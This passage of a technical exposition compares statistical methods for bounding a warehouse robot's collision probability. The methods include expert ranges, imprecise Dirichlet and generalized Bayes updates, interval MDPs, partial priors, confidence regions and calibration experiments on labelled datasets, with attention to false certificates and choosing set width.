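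With three experts, a compromise is to keep every rate that at least two of them accept. If each expert's range has a 10% chance of missing the true rate, this rule has at most a 15% chance of missing it, however the experts' errors are related. The bound is 30% for the intersection and 10% for the hull. With the supervisor included, the rule keeps rates of 0.6–0.8%, so her warning has no effect. A builder who suspects that she knows something the engineers don't should use the hull, or find out her reasons before combining the ranges.

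Screening can narrow the hull without relying on every expert being right. The builder first removes experts who score very poorly on seed questions, then takes the hull of the rest. Removing Anna would leave Ben's range of 0.6–2%. The builder should set the passing score before seeing anyone's answers about the robot.

Cella (2026), in *Valid and efficient possibilistic fusion*, studies the same choice for statistical results that rate every candidate value between 0 and 1, with at least one candidate rated 1. Such a rating is called a possibility contour. It is valid if the true value is rated 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, and likewise for every other level. Keeping all candidates that a valid contour rates above 0.05 gives a set that misses the true value at most 5% of the time. Researchers in possibility theory recommend conjunctive rules, such as taking the minimum of the ratings,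 if all the sources are reliable, and disjunctive rules, which resemble the union of the sets, if at least one may be unreliable.

Taking the minimum is the same as intersecting the sets at every level, and it has the same weakness. If two independent sources are both exactly valid, the smaller of their two ratings for the true value is at most 0.05 in 9.75% of cases, so the combined set at that level excludes the true value almost twice as often as it should. The combined ratings are usually then divided by the largest, so that the best candidate is rated 1 again. But if the sources agree, the largest combined rating is already close to 1, so the division corrects almost nothing.

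Cella therefore treats the combined rating only as a ranking of the candidates and recalibrates it before the division. For two independent sources, a minimum of m becomes 1 − (1 − m)², which turns 5% into 9.75%. If nobody knows how the sources depend on each other, doubling the minimum is safe. Cella also finds that some intuitive rules become inefficient after recalibration, so they may give a wider set than necessary. But recalibration assumes that each source is already valid, and Anna's ranges are far from valid.

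### Updating every prior on the log

The hull of Anna's and Ben's ranges for the collision rate is 0.2% to 2%. A builder can treat this range as a set of priors and use Bayes' rule to update each one with the robot's log, a procedure Walley called the generalized Bayes rule. Walter and Coolen (2016) note in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement* that this procedure keeps the resulting bounds coherent.

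The IDM's formula still applies, but the prior mean now ranges only from 0.2% to 2%. Let the strength s be 50, so that the experts' opinion counts as much as 50 moves. With one collision in 200 moves, the bounds are

(1 + 50 · 0.002)/250 = 0.44% and (1 + 50 · 0.02)/250 = 0.80%.

The robot failed the 1% limit under the IDM at s = 2. It now meets the limit because the experts' range excludes the priors under which the robot collides in more than 2% of its moves.

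The strength therefore needs support too. Walter, Augustin and Coolen (2011), in *On Prior-Data Conflict in Predictive Bernoulli Inferences*, suggest asking experts what bounds they would want after some hypothetical data. For a rare event such as a collision, one can simply ask an expert how many moves without a collision would persuade her to halve her maximum. Under the IDM's formula, that number equals the strength, s. For example, if she would lower her maximum from 2% to 1% after 50 moves without a collision, s is 50.

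A larger strength does not always help the robot pass. At s = 500, the same log gives bounds of 0.29% and 1.57%, and the robot fails. Walter and colleagues point out that the strength determines both how much weight the experts' opinion gets relative to the log and how wide the result is, because an opinion with more weight needs more data to narrow. An expert who becomes more confident in the same range of 0.2% to 2% therefore makes the final interval wider.

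Augustin warns in *On the Suboptimality of the Generalized Bayes Rule and Robust Bayesian Procedures* that a policy optimised against bounds from the updated set may not be the best available. With a single prior, the best plan before seeing the data is to take whichever action is best after updating. With a set of priors, this can fail because a different prior may be the worst one for each possible log. An agent that guards against the worst updated prior after each log may therefore do worse than one that fixed its whole plan beforehand. The bounds on the collision probability remain coherent even when this happens.

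### When the log contradicts the experts

If the log contains 20 collisions instead of one, the same rule gives bounds of 8.0% and 8.4%. A robot that collides in 2% of its moves would have at least 20 collisions in 200 moves only about five times in a billion, so the experts were almost certainly wrong or something has changed. But the interval is still 0.36 percentage points wide, the same as after one collision.

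This happens because the width after N logged moves is s times the width of the experts' range, divided by N + s, so it doesn't depend on the number of collisions. Walter and Augustin (2009), in *Imprecision and prior-data conflict in generalized Bayesian inference*, showed that a broad class of models, including the IDM with prior information, has this defect. They proposed that the interval should widen as the data move further from prior expectations.

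They solve this by letting the strength vary as well as the prior mean. Walter and colleagues credit Walley's 1991 book with this idea for events that either happen or don't, and Walter and Augustin extended it to many other kinds of data. For the robot, suppose the experts' opinion counts as between 10 and 50 moves.

| Weight of the experts' range | 1 collision in 200 | 20 collisions in 200 |
|---|---|---|
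| 50 moves | 0.44–0.80% | 8.0–8.4% |
| 10 moves | 0.49–0.57% | 9.5–9.6% |
| 10 to 50 moves | 0.44–0.80% | 8.0–9.6% |

With one collision, the variable weight changes nothing. With 20, it makes the interval more than four times as wide, because priors that give way easily now disagree with those that don't. If the strength runs from s₁ to s₂ and d is the distance from the observed frequency to the nearest end of the experts' range, the variable weight adds

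d · N(s₂ − s₁) / ((N + s₁)(N + s₂))

to the width. Here d is 8 percentage points, which adds about 1.2 points.

Walter and colleagues criticise this extra width for appearing as soon as the observed frequency leaves the experts' range, however few trials there are. In their example, 7 successes in 10 trials count as a conflict if the prior range ended at 60%. For the robot, 5 collisions in 200 moves would also count as a conflict, although a robot with a 2% collision rate has at least 5 in 37% of such logs. This does little practical harm here because the extra width is only 0.08 points.

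They also tried other sets of priors and an approach that weights two separate inferences, one using the experts' range and one starting from near-ignorance. Walter and Coolen later designed a boat-shaped set of priors that also narrows the result when the data agree especially well with the prior. The rectangular set of means and strengths does not produce this extra narrowing.

Like the IDM's bounds, these intervals have no stated coverage. For 20 collisions in 200 moves, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 6.2% to 15.0%, while the widened interval of 8.0–9.6% doesn't include the observed frequency of 10%. The extra width is a useful warning, but the widened interval can't be relied on to contain the true collision rate.

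### Linearly updating intervals in an MDP

Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, applied Walter and Augustin's idea to interval MDPs. Each transition gets a prior interval for its probability and a range of strengths for that prior. After collecting data, the method updates the intervals, computes a policy for the worst case and reports the policy's predicted performance. If the result isn't good enough, the method collects more data and repeats these steps. The operator can stop at any point and use the current policy.

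The method tests for conflict across all the next states of an action together. If any observed frequency is below its lower bound, the method calculates every lower bound with the smaller strength. If any is above its upper bound, it does the same for every upper bound. When a move has only two outcomes, too many collisions also mean too few clear moves, so both ends of the collision interval switch to the smaller strength. After 20 collisions in 200 moves, the robot's interval would be 9.5–9.6%, which is closer to the logged frequency but narrower than with a fixed weight of 50 moves. A builder who wants conflict to widen the set can calculate each bound separately, which gives 8.0–9.6%.

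Suilen and colleagues compared linearly updating intervals with PAC intervals from Hoeffding's inequality, with single estimates and with UCRL2, an established reinforcement learning algorithm. They used six small environments, including a slippery grid, a simulated aircraft avoiding a collision and two betting games, and repeated each experiment 100 times. The updating intervals started at 0.01% to 99.99%, which ruled out almost nothing, with strengths of 5 to 10. The PAC intervals had an error rate of 1%.

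In every environment, the updating intervals were the first to lead to an optimal policy, although PAC intervals did about as well in some. The updating intervals also gave the most accurate estimates of the policy's performance. The single estimates often overstated that performance, while all three interval methods usually did not.

These results show that the updating intervals are efficient, but they are not evidence of coverage. The paper's formula for the PAC intervals divides their half-width by the number of transitions, whereas the union bound requires dividing the error rate by that number. Intervals computed from the paper's formula would be too narrow to provide the guarantee it claims for them.

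The updating intervals have a clearer advantage when the environment changes. Suilen and colleagues swapped the transition probabilities in one environment after a set number of runs, which they varied from 100 to 100,000. They left out the PAC intervals, whose guarantee assumes a fixed distribution. Of the remaining methods, only the updating intervals led to an optimal policy both before and after the change. They made this possible by capping the strength, which otherwise grows with every observation.

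For example, suppose the robot has collided in 0.5% of its first 10,000 moves. The operator then resurfaces the floor, and the robot collides in 8 of the next 200 moves. If the old data keep their full weight, the estimate rises only to about 0.57%. If their weight is capped at 200 moves, it rises to 2.25%. A lower cap makes the method adapt faster, but the intervals narrow more slowly when nothing has changed.

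Schnitzer, Abate and Parker's later method for varying environments allows such intervals only in training. This seems right, because a poor interval reduces performance when used in training but could make the certificate false when used in verification.

### Intersecting the experts' range with a confidence region

A builder who needs the set to contain the true collision rate with a guaranteed minimum probability can get a range from the experts, compute a confidence region from the log separately, and then take their overlap. If the experts' range misses the true rate with probability at most δ₁ and the confidence region misses it with probability at most δ₂, the overlap misses it with probability at most δ₁ + δ₂, even if the two errors are related.

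Suppose both error rates are 5%. After one collision in 200 moves, the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 0.01% to 2.8%, and the experts' range runs from 0.2% to 2%. The overlap is the experts' range, so the log has not lowered the maximum below 2%, and the robot fails the 1% limit. If there were no further collisions, the log would start to lower the maximum after 277 moves in total and bring it to 1% after 555. Updating the priors gave 0.80% after only 200 moves, but without a coverage guarantee.

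With 20 collisions, the two ranges don't overlap. If both have the stated error rates, this happens at most 10% of the time, so an empty set is evidence that at least one of those error rates is wrong. The builder can decide in advance to use the confidence region alone when the set is empty, which here gives 6.2–15.0%. This rule keeps the total error rate at or below 10%, because the final set can miss the true rate only if the experts' range or the confidence region does.

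Intersection is most useful when data are scarce. After 20 moves on wet floors without a collision, the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the collision probability is 17%. If experts can defend a maximum of 5%, intersection lowers the bound to that value. For a transition that never appears in the log, the experts' range replaces the vacuous bounds of 0 and 1.

The experts' error rates add up across transitions. If experts give separate ranges for 20 transitions, each with a 5% error rate, the upper bound on the chance that at least one range is wrong reaches 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Logging more moves can't reduce the experts' part of the total error. It is therefore better to ask experts about a few quantities that affect many transitions, such as the reliability of a brake, than about each transition. The 5% should come from the experts' record on seed questions, not from their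 own confidence.

### Partial priors with a guarantee

Martin (2022), in *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, I. First results*, defined a kind of validity that covers everything from no prior information, through partial information, to a single complete prior. Martin, Singer and Williams (2025), in *Valid and efficient possibilistic structure learning in Gaussian linear regression*, developed it for deciding which variables belong in a regression. The general construction has two steps and also applies to a collision rate.

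The experts first rate every candidate between 0 and 1. As with conformal p-values, the highest rating in any group of candidates is an upper limit on that group's probability, and these limits define a credal set of priors. The method then ranks the candidates by likelihood times rating and converts each rank into a plausibility. Suppose the true candidate were drawn from a prior in the credal set and a log were then generated from it. Each prior gives a probability that the drawn candidate would rank at least as low on its own log as the candidate being assessed ranks on the real log. The largest of these probabilities is the assessed candidate's plausibility. The final set keeps every candidate whose plausibility exceeds δ.

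Martin and colleagues prove that this set misses the true value with probability at most δ under every prior that the experts' ratings allow. The ratings already include the experts' doubt, so no extra term is needed for it.

In the Bayesian example with collision rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 2% and 10%, experts might consider the two lower rates fully plausible and give the two higher ones a combined probability of at most 5%. After one collision in 200 moves, the 2% rate would then have a plausibility of about 0.5%, compared with 9% without the experts' opinion. At δ = 5%, their opinion therefore removes the 2% rate from the set and leaves 0.1% and 0.5%, so the robot meets the 1% limit.

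However, this guarantee is weaker than ordinary coverage, which must hold whatever the robot's true collision rate is. If the true rate were 2%, the set would exclude it whenever the log had three collisions or fewer, which happens in about 43% of logs. The theorem allows this because, according to the experts, such robots make up at most 5% of cases. If the experts rate every candidate 1, the credal set contains every prior, including those that put all their probability on a single rate, and the guarantee becomes ordinary coverage.

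To test the theorem, Martin and colleagues simulated 10,000 datasets with three possible variables and a prior that favoured simple models. Their sets reached the target coverage at nearly every level, and they attribute the slight shortfall to approximations in their calculation. Bayesian sets based on a single compatible prior sometimes fell well short of the target. In a study of 97 men with prostate cancer and eight possible variables, the 95% set contained 43 of the 256 possible models under a moderate preference for simplicity and 9 under a stronger one. The strength of the prior opinion can therefore largely determine how many models the set contains.

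Martin and colleagues recommend obtaining the ratings by asking experts how surprised they would be by each value. A value that wouldn't surprise them at all gets a 1, and one that would astonish them gets a rating near 0. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give ranges that are too narrow, but consider this "not too concerning" because the ratings are only the prior, not the final inference.

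The theorem's error guarantee holds only for priors that the ratings allow, which is a serious concern for a safety limit. Suppose the experts' ratings put the share of such robots that collide in 2% of their moves at no more than 5%, but the true share is 30%. The set would then miss the true rate about 14% of the time, nearly three times the stated error rate. Builders who use this method should therefore use seed questions to check how often the truth falls on values that the experts rated as very surprising.

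## Choosing how wide the set should be

The four upper bounds on the probability of a collision all come from the robot's log of 200 moves with one collision, but the largest is more than seven times the smallest. The last column of the table treats each bound as a constant rate and gives the probability of at least one collision in 100 moves.

| Method | Upper bound per move | Meets a 5% limit | At least one collision in 100 moves |
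|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency, for comparison | 0.5% | yes | 39% |
| IDM, s = 2 | 1.5% | yes | 78% |
| Clopper–Pearson, δ = 5% | 2.8% | yes | 94% |
| Hoeffding, δ = 5% | 10.1% | no | 99.998% |
| L1 ball, δ = 5% | 11.4% | no | 99.9995% |

All four bounds exceed the 1% limit. If the operator accepted collisions in 5% of moves, the verdict would depend on the method, even though the robot and the log are the same.

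Some of this width is avoidable. The last three bounds all have at least 95% coverage, so a builder who only needs a limit on collisions gains nothing from the extra width of Hoeffding's bound or the L1 ball. The IDM's bound is lower still, but it has no stated coverage. A builder should replace loose inequalities before considering a different error rate.

### Why wide sets become vacuous over many moves

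If a robot collides with probability p on each move, the probability of at least one collision in n moves is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is above 95% once pn exceeds 3. This happens after 29 moves if p is set to Hoeffding's bound, and after 108 if it is set to the Clopper–Pearson bound. From then on, the verifier reports nearly the same probability for a good robot as for a bad one.

The table's 78% for the IDM is slightly too high, because the IDM's bound is an average over possible collision rates, not a fixed rate. The exact upper probability of a collision in 100 moves is 70%.

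Suppose the operator wants the probability of any collision in 100 moves to be at most 5%. The collision rate per move must then be at most about 0.05%. With a one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson bound, a robot needs 5,841 moves without a collision to show this. With Hoeffding's inequality, it needs about 5.7 million. The extra moves required by a loose inequality may be manageable when checking a single move, but can make it impossible to check a whole shift.

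### How narrow sets fail

A narrow set can exclude the truth even when the statistics are correct, for example when the model class is wrong. Suppose the robot collides on 0.2% of dry moves and 5% of wet ones, a tenth of its moves are on wet floors, and the builder assumes a single rate for all moves. The average rate is 0.68%. After 20,000 moves with 136 collisions, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.57% to 0.80%, and the true rate on wet floors is about six times the upper end.

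The same set also fails if conditions change. If the robot moves to a site where half the floor is wet, its average collision rate rises to 2.6%, more than three times the set's upper bound. The earlier log of 200 moves gave an upper bound of 2.8%, which would have covered the new rate, but only because the scarce data made the set wide. Collecting more data from the old site narrowed the set until it excluded that rate.

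Outcomes with no category in the log are harder to notice. If a worker has to jump out of the robot's way, the log may still show a completed move. The admissible set then has no outcome for this event, so a verifier can't limit its probability, however wide the intervals for the other outcomes are.

### Certificates selected because they passed

All 1,000 robots submitted in the earlier example broke the limit, so every certificate was false. Even when only some robots break the limit, the share of certificates that are false can be much larger than δ.

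Suppose B robots break the limit and each passes with probability δ, while G robots meet the limit and each passes with probability r. The expected share of false certificates is then roughly

Bδ / (Bδ + Gr).

For example, suppose manufacturers submit 1,000 robots, of which 900 break the limit. At δ = 5%, up to 45 of those 900 pass. If all 45 pass, along with half of the 100 good robots, 47% of the 95 certificates are false. If the set is so wide that only 10 good robots pass, the share could reach 82%. It will usually be lower, because a loose inequality such as Hoeffding's also passes fewer bad robots than δ allows.

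Repeated testing has a similar effect. A bad robot with a 5% chance of passing on each fresh log has a 51% chance of passing at least once in 14 tests. If the manufacturer submits only the log that passed, the auditor can't tell it from an honest first attempt. Choosing the method after seeing the results is another form of selection. Under a 2% limit, for example, the robot passes with the IDM and fails with every other method in the table.

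An auditor can reduce the problem by requiring manufacturers to register each test before it begins and to report the failures. A smaller δ also helps. In the example, a δ of 0.3% would reduce the share of false certificates to about 5%, if the same 50 good robots still passed. Dividing δ by the number of submissions limits the probability that at least one certificate is false.

### What a smaller error rate can't fix

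Lowering the error rate δ widens the set surprisingly little. For the robot's log, making δ 50,000 times smaller, from 5% to one in a million, only about doubles Hoeffding's half-width, from 9.6 to 19.0 percentage points. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound triples, from 2.8% to 8.4%, but is still below Hoeffding's bound at δ = 5%.

But this extra width protects only against an unlucky sample. Suppose there is a 3% chance that an assumption behind the set is false, for instance because collisions depend on something missing from the log. The probability that the set misses the truth is at most 8% when δ is 5%, and at most about 3.0001% when δ is one in a million. In the inequality that adds ε and δ, this 3% is added to δ, and raising the confidence level does not reduce it. A certificate that gives a one-in-a-million error rate but omits the 3% would mislead readers.

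### Explicit allowances for model error

The builder can instead widen the set by a stated margin. Simeone describes two such margins, each a maximum distance from a nominal model. One allows for a change in how often each state occurs, and the other allows for a change in how observations relate to the state. For the robot, the first might cover a floor that is wet more often, and the second a camera that has slipped out of alignment.

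If the builder measures the change by total variation distance, the margin adds directly to the upper probability of a collision. A margin of 2 percentage points raises the Clopper–Pearson bound from 2.8% to 4.8%, which still meets a 5% limit, but a margin of 3 points raises it to 5.8%, and the robot no longer meets the limit.

A margin on a quantity that engineers understand, such as the share of moves made on wet floor, is easier to defend and often tighter than one on the final probability. Suppose that share could rise from 10% to 50%. The total variation distance between the old and new mixtures of conditions is 40 points, and adding this to the collision bound would make it useless. With separate collision rates for wet and dry floors, such as the 5% and 0.2% above, the builder can calculate that the same change raises the average rate only to 2.6%.

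Dalrymple and colleagues allow the model to be wrong at each step with probability at most ε, given that it has been right so far. The model is then right at all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 0.1%, this bound is the 82% already mentioned for 200 steps, but only 37% for 1,000 steps. Keeping the bound at 99% over 200 steps would require an ε of about 1 in 20,000.

The condition "given that it has been right so far" means the errors don't have to be independent, but ε has to hold in every situation the robot can reach. A model that is almost never wrong in the main hall may be wrong constantly on the loading dock, where an ε of 0.1% would be too low. The rule includes no method for estimating ε. Builders could count the steps on which the model's predictions failed, but they would need about 3,000 steps without a failure to support 0.1% with 95% confidence, and those steps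 would have to resemble future ones.

The rule is also cautious, because it treats every model error as a violation of the specification. If engineers could show that at most 1 in 50 model errors leads to a collision, the upper bound on the probability of a collision from model errors over 200 steps would fall from 18% to about 0.4%. They would then also have to justify the 1 in 50 figure.

### Sets smaller than a confidence region

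Margins make the set wider, but a much smaller set can be enough for a single policy and a single specification. A bound is guaranteed to be valid if the set contains the true model, but it can also be valid when the set excludes it.

A set containing a single false model can bound the probability of a collision on one move as well as a complete confidence region does. Suppose that in the set's only model the robot completes 97.65% of its moves, collides in 2.35% and never stalls. This model is certainly false, since the log contains nine stalls. But 2.35% is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the collision rate, and a bound computed this way is at least the true rate for at least 95% of logs.

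*Beyond Confidence Regions*, by Marek Petrik and Reazul Hasan Russel, applied this idea to MDPs in 2019. A confidence region gives valid bounds for every policy and every value function at once, which is more than an operator with one policy needs. Let V be the worst-case values computed for the chosen policy, and let p* be the true distribution over next states for a state and the action that the policy takes there. The bound is valid if, in every state,

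min over μ in P(s,a) of Σ μ(s′)·V(s′) ≤ Σ p*(s′)·V(s′).

The condition holds when the true distribution p* is in P(s,a), and also whenever the set contains any distribution that is at least as bad as p* for this particular V. In 2015, Vishal Gupta had already built sets for robust optimisation that are not confidence regions, but Petrik and Russel considered his setting too different to carry over directly to MDPs.

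The reduction can be large when there are many possible next states. The standard L1 radius contains a term 2^S, where S is the number of states, because it protects against every way of dividing the states into good and bad ones. Petrik and Russel show that S can replace 2^S if the builder knows the order of the states from best to worst. With 100 states, one action in each, 200 observations per state and δ = 5%, the radius falls from 0.88 to 0.35. They also used this smaller set when the order was uncertain, to see how far such bounds could be improved, but the guarantee does not apply in those cases.

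Their main method fits the set to the value functions that matter. It draws many models from a Bayesian posterior and starts with a guess at V. For each state and action, it finds a level that Σ p*(s′)·V(s′) exceeds with posterior probability 1 − δ/(SA), where A is the number of actions. It then builds a set that reaches down to this level and solves the robust MDP to get a new V. If the set is not safe for the new V, the method builds one that is safe for this V and all the earlier ones, and repeats.

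This circular procedure is valid because the guarantee is a posterior probability, which is conditional on the log, so the policy computed from the log is fixed too. Coverage is defined over repeated logs, and each one could lead to a different policy. A builder who wants coverage could choose the policy using one part of the log and compute the bound on the rest.

The small set can give a false certificate if someone later reuses it for a different policy or specification. Suppose a new policy leaves a stalled robot in the aisle, where a forklift hits it half the time. If the true rates equal the logged ones, the probability of harm per move is 0.5% plus half of 4.5%, or 2.75%. The set with one member contains no stalls, so it still gives a bound of 2.35%, and the certificate is false. The three Clopper–Pearson intervals that share δ = 5% allow at most 3.4% collisions and, at that rate,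 at most 6.6% stalls, which gives a valid but looser bound of 6.7%. A certificate based on a reduced set should therefore name the policy and the specification, and any change to either requires a new calculation.

Later researchers have kept the central point, including Kueffner and colleagues, who bounded the value directly. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* also notes that containment is sufficient but not necessary, and its experiments measure how much this matters.

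### Experiments on coverage and size

To measure containment, researchers usually ask many people to label each item and treat the share of votes for each class as the true distribution, as Javanmardi and colleagues did. CIFAR-10 has images in ten classes, and ChaosNLI has sentence pairs in three classes.

*Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* uses conformal total variation balls like those for the warehouses, with target error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. For each ball, it computes the shortest list of labels that has a probability of at least 90% under every distribution in the ball. A label may be included at random with some probability, so the list's expected length need not be a whole number. For CIFAR-10, the paper uses 20% of the 10,000 test images for calibration and the rest for evaluation, and averages the results over ten random splits.

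| Dataset | Balls containing the true distribution | Lists that reach 90% under the true distribution | Average list length | Length if every distribution is admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 97% | 6.55 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 93% | 1.72 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70% | 84% | 1.18 | 9.0 |
| ChaosNLI | 89% | 98% | 2.69 | 2.7 |
| ChaosNLI | 79% | 95% | 2.67 | 2.7 |
| ChaosNLI | 70% | 92% | 2.63 | 2.7 |

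The lists reached their target more often than the balls contained the truth, as expected if containment is sufficient but not necessary for reaching the target. On CIFAR-10, raising containment from 80% to 90% made the lists nearly four times as long. Every image gets a ball of the same radius, so the images that the classifier misjudges most determine the width for all the others.

The last column gives the expected list length when the set admits every distribution. Each label must then be included with probability 90%, so the expected length is 0.9 times the number of labels. On ChaosNLI the lists were almost this long at every error rate, which means the balls had excluded little that would have shortened them. On QualityMRI, a dataset of medical images with two classes, the length was 1.80 at all three error rates, exactly what the set of all distributions would give. Containment of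 90% can therefore look like a success even when the set rules out almost nothing.

In another experiment, the researchers formed each credal set from the predictions of an ensemble of neural networks, without calibration. The lists based on these sets reached 90% for only 52% of CIFAR-10 images and 61% of ChaosNLI pairs. The researchers then calibrated the lists directly on cases with known distributions, with a target of success in 90% of cases. This raised the shares to 90% and 91%, while the average length grew from 1.09 to 1.45 labels on CIFAR-10 and from 2.00 to 2.40 on ChaosNLI. The two experiments used different models, so the comparison is rough, but calibrating the quantity that the decision requires seems to add much less width than calibrating containment.

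Calibrating with one label per image had almost no effect on CIFAR-10, where the share of lists that met the target stayed at 52%. The uncalibrated lists already contained the observed label 90% of the time, so on average there was nothing to correct, even though nearly half of the individual lists fell short.

*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) studies the trade-off between coverage and width by varying the width continuously. Its method starts with one trained classifier and moves the probability of each class up and down as far as possible while the model keeps at least a fraction α of its maximum likelihood on the training data. A smaller α gives a wider set. On ChaosNLI, the method reached both high and low coverage, while each competing method reached only part of the range. On CIFAR-10, it gave narrower sets than the closest competitor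 at high coverage and sets of similar width at medium coverage. The benchmark accompanying *probly* shows the same trade-off for several credal methods on CIFAR-10.

Hofman and colleagues define efficiency as one minus the average width of the probability intervals. Efficiency is a poor guide for a safety limit because it weights the width for completions as heavily as the width for collisions. For the robot, the IDM's set has an efficiency of 99%. The L1 ball fails even a 5% limit, despite an efficiency of 86%.

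Image labels can show whether a construction method achieves its stated coverage and how quickly the set widens as coverage rises. They are much less informative about world models, because a robot's action determines which state comes next, whereas a classifier's answer does not change the image. If the set is wrong in 10% of states and the errors are independent, a route through 20 states has an 88% chance of including at least one state where the set is wrong.

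Rare harms are even harder to handle. *probly* treats the annotators' votes as a reasonable proxy for the true distribution, but an outcome with a probability of 0.5% gets no votes from 100 people about 61% of the time. We can't use such a dataset to test whether a set contains the true probability of a rare collision.

### Rules for the width

The simplest rule is to fix a confidence level in advance. An auditor can easily check this, and it prevents the builder from adjusting the set's width until the robot passes. But the usual 95% level is a convention with no connection to the harm in question.

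A closely related method uses a likelihood threshold. The builder keeps every collision rate under which the log is at least a fraction α as probable as under the best-fitting rate. For one collision in 200 moves, the upper bound on the collision rate is 2.2% with α = 15% and 3.8% with α = 1%. With plenty of data, the 15% threshold corresponds to roughly 95% confidence for a single unknown rate, but with one collision the match is only approximate.

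In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2026) make such a set depend on local evidence. They weight each training example by its similarity to the new case and add up the weights to get the total evidence e. The set then contains every distribution whose relative entropy from the local estimate is at most ln(1/α)/e. With no similar examples, it contains every distribution.

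For 20 wet-floor moves without a collision, α = 15% gives an upper bound of 9.1% on the collision probability. If each of the 180 dry-floor moves counted as a tenth of a wet one, the bound would fall to 5.9%. Weighting the moves avoids the single radius that made the CIFAR-10 sets so wide, but the builder has to justify the weight of a tenth. If dry-floor moves provide no evidence about wet floors, the 5.9% bound is unfounded.

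Calibration on held-out cases replaces that judgement with measured errors. It is the best of these rules when there are many past cases like the new one and their true distributions are known. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* suggests that tens to a few hundred cases are often enough, which is reasonable for an error rate of 10%. For an error rate of one in a million, conformal calibration needs 999,999 cases, and for a robot manufacturer each case is a whole warehouse. Concentration inequalities need far less data to reach such error rates, but only if the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

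The stakes can also determine the error rate. Suppose a false certificate would do 100 times as much harm as wrongly refusing a good robot. An operator who minimises expected harm should certify only if the probability that the robot breaks the limit is below 1 in 101. With a uniform prior, the posterior probability that the robot's collision rate exceeds 3% is 1.6%, and the probability that it exceeds 5% is 0.04%. The operator should therefore refuse a certificate for a 3% limit and grant one for a 5% limit. This calculation needs a posterior probability because a coverage error rate ignores the share of bad robots among those submitted, which made so many certificates false in the earlier example.

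The set should be only as wide as the evidence warrants, even when the stakes are high. Löhr and colleagues separate evidence from stakes by using one parameter, α, to determine which distributions are plausible and another, τ, to determine how much weight the decision gives to bad outcomes. They minimise the average loss over the worst share τ of cases. Simeone explains that this average equals the highest expected loss over a set of distributions, those that multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/τ. At τ = 10%, this set can include a distribution that raises the probability of a collision from 0.5% to 5%. The set expresses how cautious the operator wants to be, so presenting it as the set of plausible models would confuse that caution with ignorance.

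The remaining rule is to report the largest set in which the limit still holds and let the reader judge whether it is large enough. For the robot's log and one-sided Clopper–Pearson bounds, this means finding the smallest δ at which the robot passes:

| Limit on collisions per move | Smallest δ at which the robot passes |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.04% |
| 3% | 1.6% |
| 2% | 9% |
| 1% | 40% |

At 99% confidence, a reader can conclude that the robot meets the 5% limit, but not that it meets any of the others. The smallest δ for each limit depends on the inequality used as well as the log. With Hoeffding's inequality, it would be 44% for the 5% limit.

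The first row means that a robot with a collision rate of 5% or more would produce a log this good at most 0.04% of the time. It does not describe a set built with 99.96% coverage, because the log determines δ here. The rule also leaves the final decision open, so a buyer under pressure could accept 9% where an auditor would have insisted on 1%.

The same approach works for model error. At δ = 5%, the Clopper–Pearson bound on the collision rate is about 2.2 percentage points below the 5% limit, so the guarantee still holds if a change in conditions raises the rate by no more than that margin. Engineers can compare the margin with the effect of a wet floor or a worn brake, which is easier than deciding in the abstract how wide a set should be. It makes sense to fix δ and a minimum margin before opening the log, and to publish the actual margin with the certificate.

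## Testing the set before and during use

A builder can test a construction method on imaginary robots with a known collision rate. The builder chooses a rate, simulates many logs of 200 moves, constructs the set from each log and counts how often the set contains the chosen rate. Large models need simulation, but for a single collision rate we can calculate how often the upper bound falls below the true rate:

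| True collision rate | IDM, s = 2 | One-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 13% | 0% |
| 1.5% | 20% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 24% | 1.8% |
| 2.4% | 14% | 4.6% |

A builder who simulated only the rate observed in the log, 0.5%, would conclude that neither method ever fails. The simulation should therefore cover many rates, especially those just above the safety limit, where an error produces a false certificate. With 1,000 simulated logs, the estimate of a true 5% error rate will usually fall between 3.6% and 6.4%.

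The builder should also simulate robots that break the method's assumptions. For example, a robot with an unreliable sensor might collide in 10% of its moves on one shift in five and never on the others, an average of 2%. If all 200 moves in a log come from one shift, 80% of logs contain no collisions and give a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 1.49%, which is below the 2% average. If the moves were independent, the bound would be too low in 1.8% of logs.

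### Data from other sites and periods

It is better to hold back whole sites or months than random moves from the same log, which share its floors, shifts and sensors and so can't reveal this kind of error. If the robot has 12 collisions in 200 moves at a second site, the set is in doubt, because a robot at the two-sided upper bound of 2.8% would have at least that many only about 1% of the time. Seed questions provide a similar check on experts. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) compares whole credal sets using samples from each source, and a manufacturer could use its method to compare several old sites with several new ones.

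If the probabilities differ from case to case, each case usually supplies only one outcome. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this situation. The test looks for a mixture of the set's members that is calibrated, meaning that outcomes predicted with a probability of 30% happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other predicted probability. A neural network chooses the mixture separately for each case. If no mixture is calibrated, the set does not contain the true distributions.

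Passing the test does not establish containment. If a robot's collision rate differs between wet and dry floors, as in the earlier example, a set whose only member predicts the average of 0.68% for every move is perfectly calibrated but gives the wrong collision probability for every move.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Next, the builder changes each assumption separately and records whether the robot still passes. With a limit of 3% and the original log, the results are:

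| Change | Upper bound | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| None (one-sided Clopper–Pearson, δ = 5%) | 2.35% | yes |
| IDM, s = 1 | 1.0% | yes |
| IDM, s = 2 | 1.5% | yes |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 9.2% | no |
| δ = 1% | 3.3% | no |
| Log worth only 100 independent moves, still with one collision | 4.7% | no |
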